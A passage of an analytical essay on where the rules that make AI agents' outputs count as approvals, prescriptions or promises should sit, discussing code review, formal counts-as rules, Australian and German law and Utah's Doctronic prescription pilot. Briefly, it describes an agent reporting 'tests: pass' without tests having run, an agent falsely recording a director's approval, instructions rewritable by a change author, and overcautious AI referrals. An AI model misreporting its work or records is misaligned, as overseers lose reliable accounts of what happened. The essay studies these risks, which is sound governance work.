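The same thing can happen in code review. Romanchuk and Bondar sketch a program that looks for the words "tests: pass" in an agent's report and accepts them as proof, whether or not anyone ran the tests. After a failure, the reviewer points to the passing checks, but those checks relied on the agent's report, which nobody had decided to accept as proof.

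Vercel, by contrast, openly decided that changes rated LOW could be merged without review. If one of those changes fails, perhaps nobody can say why it looked safe. But the engineers who made the rule can explain why they thought such changes could skip review, and anyone harmed can challenge their reasons.

A false record can also lead people to ask the wrong person for an explanation. If an agent wrongly records that the finance director approved a purchase, colleagues will ask the director to justify it, and an honest denial may sound like an excuse. The director could then take the blame for a decision that nobody made.

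## Where the rules that give an output its force should sit

Vercel's engineers can defend their rule about LOW-risk changes because they wrote it down and know where it is. Other rules that turn an agent's output into an approval, a payment or a promise are much harder to find. Suppose a company wants an AI reviewer's favourable verdict to count as approval for changes to documentation but not to payment code. It could put that rule in one or more of six places.

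| Place | Who can change it | Who can see it | If it fails | How to contest a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training and instructions | The model's developer, whoever writes the instructions, and sometimes an attacker | Instructions: the people who run the agent. Training: nobody, in a readable form | The agent gives a verdict it shouldn't, and the verdict looks normal | Ask the agent again, which settles nothing |
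| Harness or platform settings | Administrators and the vendor | Mostly administrators | Software applies the wrong rule every time | Ask an administrator |
| Signed record | The signer, by issuing a new one | Whoever receives it | The check rejects a good act or passes a bad one | Compare the record with what happened |
| Written policy | Management | Staff | Nothing stops the act | Complain to a manager or auditor |
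| Contract | The parties together | The parties | One party owes the other a remedy | Go to court or arbitration |
| Statute | The legislature | Everyone | A court decides whether the act stands | Appeal, or ask a court to review it |

The rule that gives an output its force is easiest to put in the model's instructions, but that is the least reliable place for it. For example, the author of a change can rewrite Copilot's instructions. The same instruction can also affect two models differently, as the cancellation policy did in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

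A more basic problem is that an instruction affects the agent's verdicts but not whether they count. It can supply the constitutive rule only if people have already agreed to go by whatever the agent concludes.

A signed record can state its limits, as a payment mandate does, so a shop or an auditor outside the company can check them. But its force always depends on a rule outside the record. A shop, for example, accepts a mandate because it has joined a payment scheme whose rules require it to.

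A written policy usually expresses what the company meant better than a setting does, and staff can read it and challenge it, but it doesn't stop anyone from merging. A contract doesn't either, but the company can't change it alone, which matters to a customer who is paying for independent review.

### Writing the rule out in full

Researchers who study multi-agent systems have developed languages for stating such rules explicitly. One approach, Situated Artificial Institutions, builds on Searle's work. In *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management*, De Brito, Hübner and Boissier (2019) write its constitutive rules as ⟨*x*, *y*, *t*, *m*⟩, meaning that *x* counts as *y* once event *t* has happened and while condition *m* holds. In an auction, for example, a raised hand can count as a bid.

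A rule for Copilot's approval of a pull request *P* could look like this:

```
review(P, copilot, approve) count-as approved(P)
  when submitted(P, copilot)
  while approvals_on and paths_allowed(P)
        and not changed_since_review(P)
```

If somebody adds a commit, the last condition fails and *P* stops counting as approved. Anything that depends on this status lapses too. For example, if being approved counts as being ready to merge, *P* is no longer ready to merge.

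Writing the rule out shows whether turning off an agent's power to approve or promise also cancels the approvals and promises it has already made, which a settings page can hide. Currently, turning Copilot's approvals off also cancels the approvals it has already given. That may be sensible for changes nobody has merged yet, but a shop that copied this pattern for refunds could cancel every refund it owed by turning off a setting. For a promise, the system should check the setting only when the agent makes the promise.

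De Brito and colleagues keep these constitutive rules separate from norms, which state what people must do. A norm such as "merge only approved changes" refers to a status, and the constitutive rules determine what has that status. This keeps norms short, but an administrator can make a new kind of output count as an approval without changing the norm, and someone who reviews only changes to the policy document would miss it.

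The languages InstAL and eFLINT also connect events in the world to institutional events. According to Marino and colleagues, InstAL does this with counts-as events and eFLINT with an instruction that synchronizes the two kinds of event. In either language, a designer could link submitting a review to approving a change. Marino and colleagues object that both languages leave the relation between duties and powers implicit.

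*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a more ambitious design. A human expert first writes an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and rules in a field. A language model then derives roles from it. Each role has its own tasks and its own slice of the data, and the types in the program's code keep an agent within its role. Agents can only propose changes. A component called a "meta-agent" uses a fixed checklist to compare each proposal with invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, then accepts or rejects the proposal and logs the decision.

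Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one tries to spend $45,000 while the other tries to spend $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. If each agent can check only its own spending, both purchases may go through. The meta-agent can check the total and rejects the second purchase.

Sterling designed the system for a subtler case in medical billing. An Arizona health programme covers three detailed drug tests in 90 days for a patient who has been abstinent for over 90 days, but only one per week after a relapse. If a patient has a detailed test on 23 March and a quick test finds opioids on 26 March, the weekly limit applies and the programme won't pay for another detailed test that day. A billing agent that hasn't seen the new result would treat the test as covered.

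Sterling proves that if the system starts in a state that satisfies the invariants, no proposal from an agent can lead to one that violates them, even if the agents are malicious. The guarantee covers only the invariants as written, and Sterling acknowledges that the system will enforce a badly specified invariant just as reliably as a good one.

The experts write the ontology, but Sterling has a language model derive the invariants from it. A model could therefore draft the rule that gives other models' proposals their force. The evidence that models derive invariants well is Sterling's own experience. Sterling suggests that a person check the invariants by following a patient, or whatever else the system tracks, through every stage of the process. A company should treat that check as essential, because that is when somebody with authority adopts the rule.

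### When a statute makes the computer's output a decision

Legislatures can also write counts-as rules. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the minister's control. The law then treats the program's decisions as the minister's own. This removes the obstacle in *Pintarich*, where there was no decision because no official had reached a conclusion. It also makes clear whose decision an applicant is challenging.

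The drawback is that a program's mistakes count as the minister's decisions too. Section 495B partly remedies this by letting the minister replace certain computer-based decisions with ones more favourable to the applicant. It is also unclear how much control a minister has over a language model that may answer the same application in two ways.

Germany's rule is narrower. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG), an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgement. Under section 24, the authority must also consider relevant facts a person raises that the automated process would miss. A waiver of interest that depends on fairness, like the one Pintarich wanted, would fail the section 35a test. The exclusion of discretion and judgement also rules out many cases in which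 a language model would be more useful than ordinary software.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah is trying an approach between a statute and a contract. Its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can agree to relax state rules for one company for a limited time. The office describes these agreements as a way to gather evidence before the state permanently changes its laws, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*.

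In October 2025, the office and the state's licensing division signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI "authorize the renewal" of prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. It covers about 190 common drugs and no controlled substances. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label. The system checks a prescription database, asks about side effects and other medicines, and then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor.

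Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month. So the same output starts as a recommendation and later becomes the renewal itself. This is status promotion done openly, because officials signed and published the plan.

The agreement lets the AI authorize renewals and commits the licensing division not to punish Doctronic for this, but a promise not to punish does not by itself make a renewal valid. The church could punish Makinson's priest for performing a marriage that was still valid. An AI system could also issue an invalid prescription that nobody punishes. The law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* raises the questions of whether existing legal definitions of "prescriber" exclude AI unless a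 legislature says otherwise, and whether patients can transfer these renewals to pharmacies in other states.

The agreement also protects doctors from professional discipline if they serve only as the "named prescriber" and have no direct contact with the patient. A renewal can therefore carry the name of a doctor who never considered it. Including the name may help a pharmacy's software process the renewal, but it makes the record an unreliable indication of who decided.

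The law professor Sara Gerke points out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that Utah can't waive federal law, and the agreement leaves federal law in place. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the agency not intervening, and the agency could start to intervene without any change in the law.

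Patients can contest a result by asking for a doctor, complaining to the state office or suing, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to a doctor. It is less clear who would have to pay for a harmful mistake. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not yet settled whether the company has the responsibility a signing doctor normally has.

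The arrangement did worse on visibility. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board sent a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension and saying it had learned of the partnership only once the system was live. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

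Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership, so doctors were still authorizing every renewal. The agreement's first term was 12 months, and it could be extended once by up to 12 more. The article also says that 10% of cases are checked in the second phase, whereas the signed plan requires a review of every case. The article may be simplifying, but the office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the published agreement isn't a reliable guide to the current rule.

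In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had not agreed, so the second review could only add agreements. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, though an outside test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

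Utah expanded the programme again in October 2026, approving three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). One of them, from Nolla Health, covers first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. A doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will prescribe by itself and a doctor will review its prescriptions daily.

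### Code, judgement or law

The case for putting rules in code is that software applies them consistently, regardless of how persuasive a request is. If ordinary code limits an agent to editing documentation, a malicious comment in a file can't make that code allow a change to payments. People can also test the rule before relying on it.

But code can check only what somebody thought to encode. Suppose a change to the documentation gives customers a new bank account to pay into. The change passes the check because the file is in the permitted folder, though any attentive reader would stop it.

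Gaps like this lead some people to favour relying on the model's judgement. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that nobody can write instructions that cover every situation an agent will meet. Human agents fill the gaps in a contract by looking to laws and social norms, but these have gaps too. In the essay's example, an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer. Many people on social media accuse one supplier of not paying its taxes, or a lower court finds it guilty of this. No list of rules will settle in every case how much weight the agent's community gives to such accusations or rulings, so the agent has to work it out.

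This is a convincing argument that agents need judgement, but it doesn't follow that their judgement should determine what counts. An agent may predict correctly that a court would find the supplier guilty, but its prediction isn't a verdict, and the supplier can't appeal against it. The essay's position is close to this, since it calls for new institutions that give agents authoritative answers at the speed they work.

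A reasonable compromise is to let an agent use its judgement to withhold force from an output, but never to add force. The reviewer could refuse to approve the suspicious change to the documentation, even though its approval would count under the settings, but it could not approve a change to payment code. The drawback is that a cautious agent sends people unnecessary work. In Utah, doctors thought 31% of the cases the AI declined to renew were overly cautious referrals.

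Unlike code or a model, law can bind people who never agreed to a company's terms, and it can give them a court that is independent of the company. A visa applicant needs this far more than a software developer does. Utah's temporary agreements are an answer to the usual objection that legislatures are too slow to keep up with AI, but they also show a drawback of acting quickly, since the medical board had no say before the system went live. A statute can avoid much of the problem by establishing who is accountable for a decision and how to challenge it, while leaving the technical limits to rules that officials can update.

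Where the authoritative version of a rule should sit depends on whom it binds. Company policy is enough for a rule that binds the company's own staff, but a rule that binds customers needs to be in a contract, and one that binds people subject to public power needs to be in a statute. Settings should carry out the rule, and signed records can help prove that somebody followed it, but neither should be the only place where the rule exists.

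### When the platform counts what the policy forbids

When a rule is kept in several places, the versions can conflict. Suppose a company's policy requires a person other than the author to approve every change to payment code, but the administrator who turned on Copilot's approvals forgot to exclude the payments folder. Copilot then approves a change to that folder, the merge box turns green, and a developer merges the change.

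Whether the change was approved depends on which rule supplies the word "approved":

```
review(P, copilot, approve) count-as platform_approved(P)
  while approvals_on
review(P, H, approve) count-as policy_approved(P)
  while employee(H) and not author(H, P)
```

The developer was able to merge the change but had no right to under the policy. Marino and colleagues' method would flag this mismatch as an "illegitimate ability", but only after the company had decided which rule prevails, because they assume in their model that somebody has already resolved any conflicts between policies.

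The policy should prevail over the setting, even though the setting is newer and developers see the merge box every day but may never open the policy. A newer rule replaces an older one only if the person who made it had the authority to do so. The administrator's job was to carry out the policy, and forgetting a folder is not a decision to amend it. It would be different if the executive in charge of the policy had deliberately turned on approvals for payment code, or if management had known about them for months and let them continue.

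If the policy prevails, the change never had the approval it needed. It is still in the product, though, so the company has to take several steps:

1. A qualified person reviews the change now and either ratifies it or has it removed.
2. The administrator excludes the payments folder from Copilot's approvals.
3. Somebody searches the review history for other payment changes that Copilot has approved since the setting changed.
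4. The company checks whether it promised any customer that a person would review such code. If it did, it broke that promise when it released the change, even if the code is perfect.

But the stricter rule should not always apply. Suppose a shop's software lets its support agent offer refunds of up to $200, while an internal policy sets the limit at $100. The agent promises a customer $150. The customer, like the supplier dealing with a purchasing manager, had no way to know about the $100 limit, so the shop should generally honour the promise. If the limit was on the returns page that the customer had just read, the shop has a much better case for refusing the other $50.
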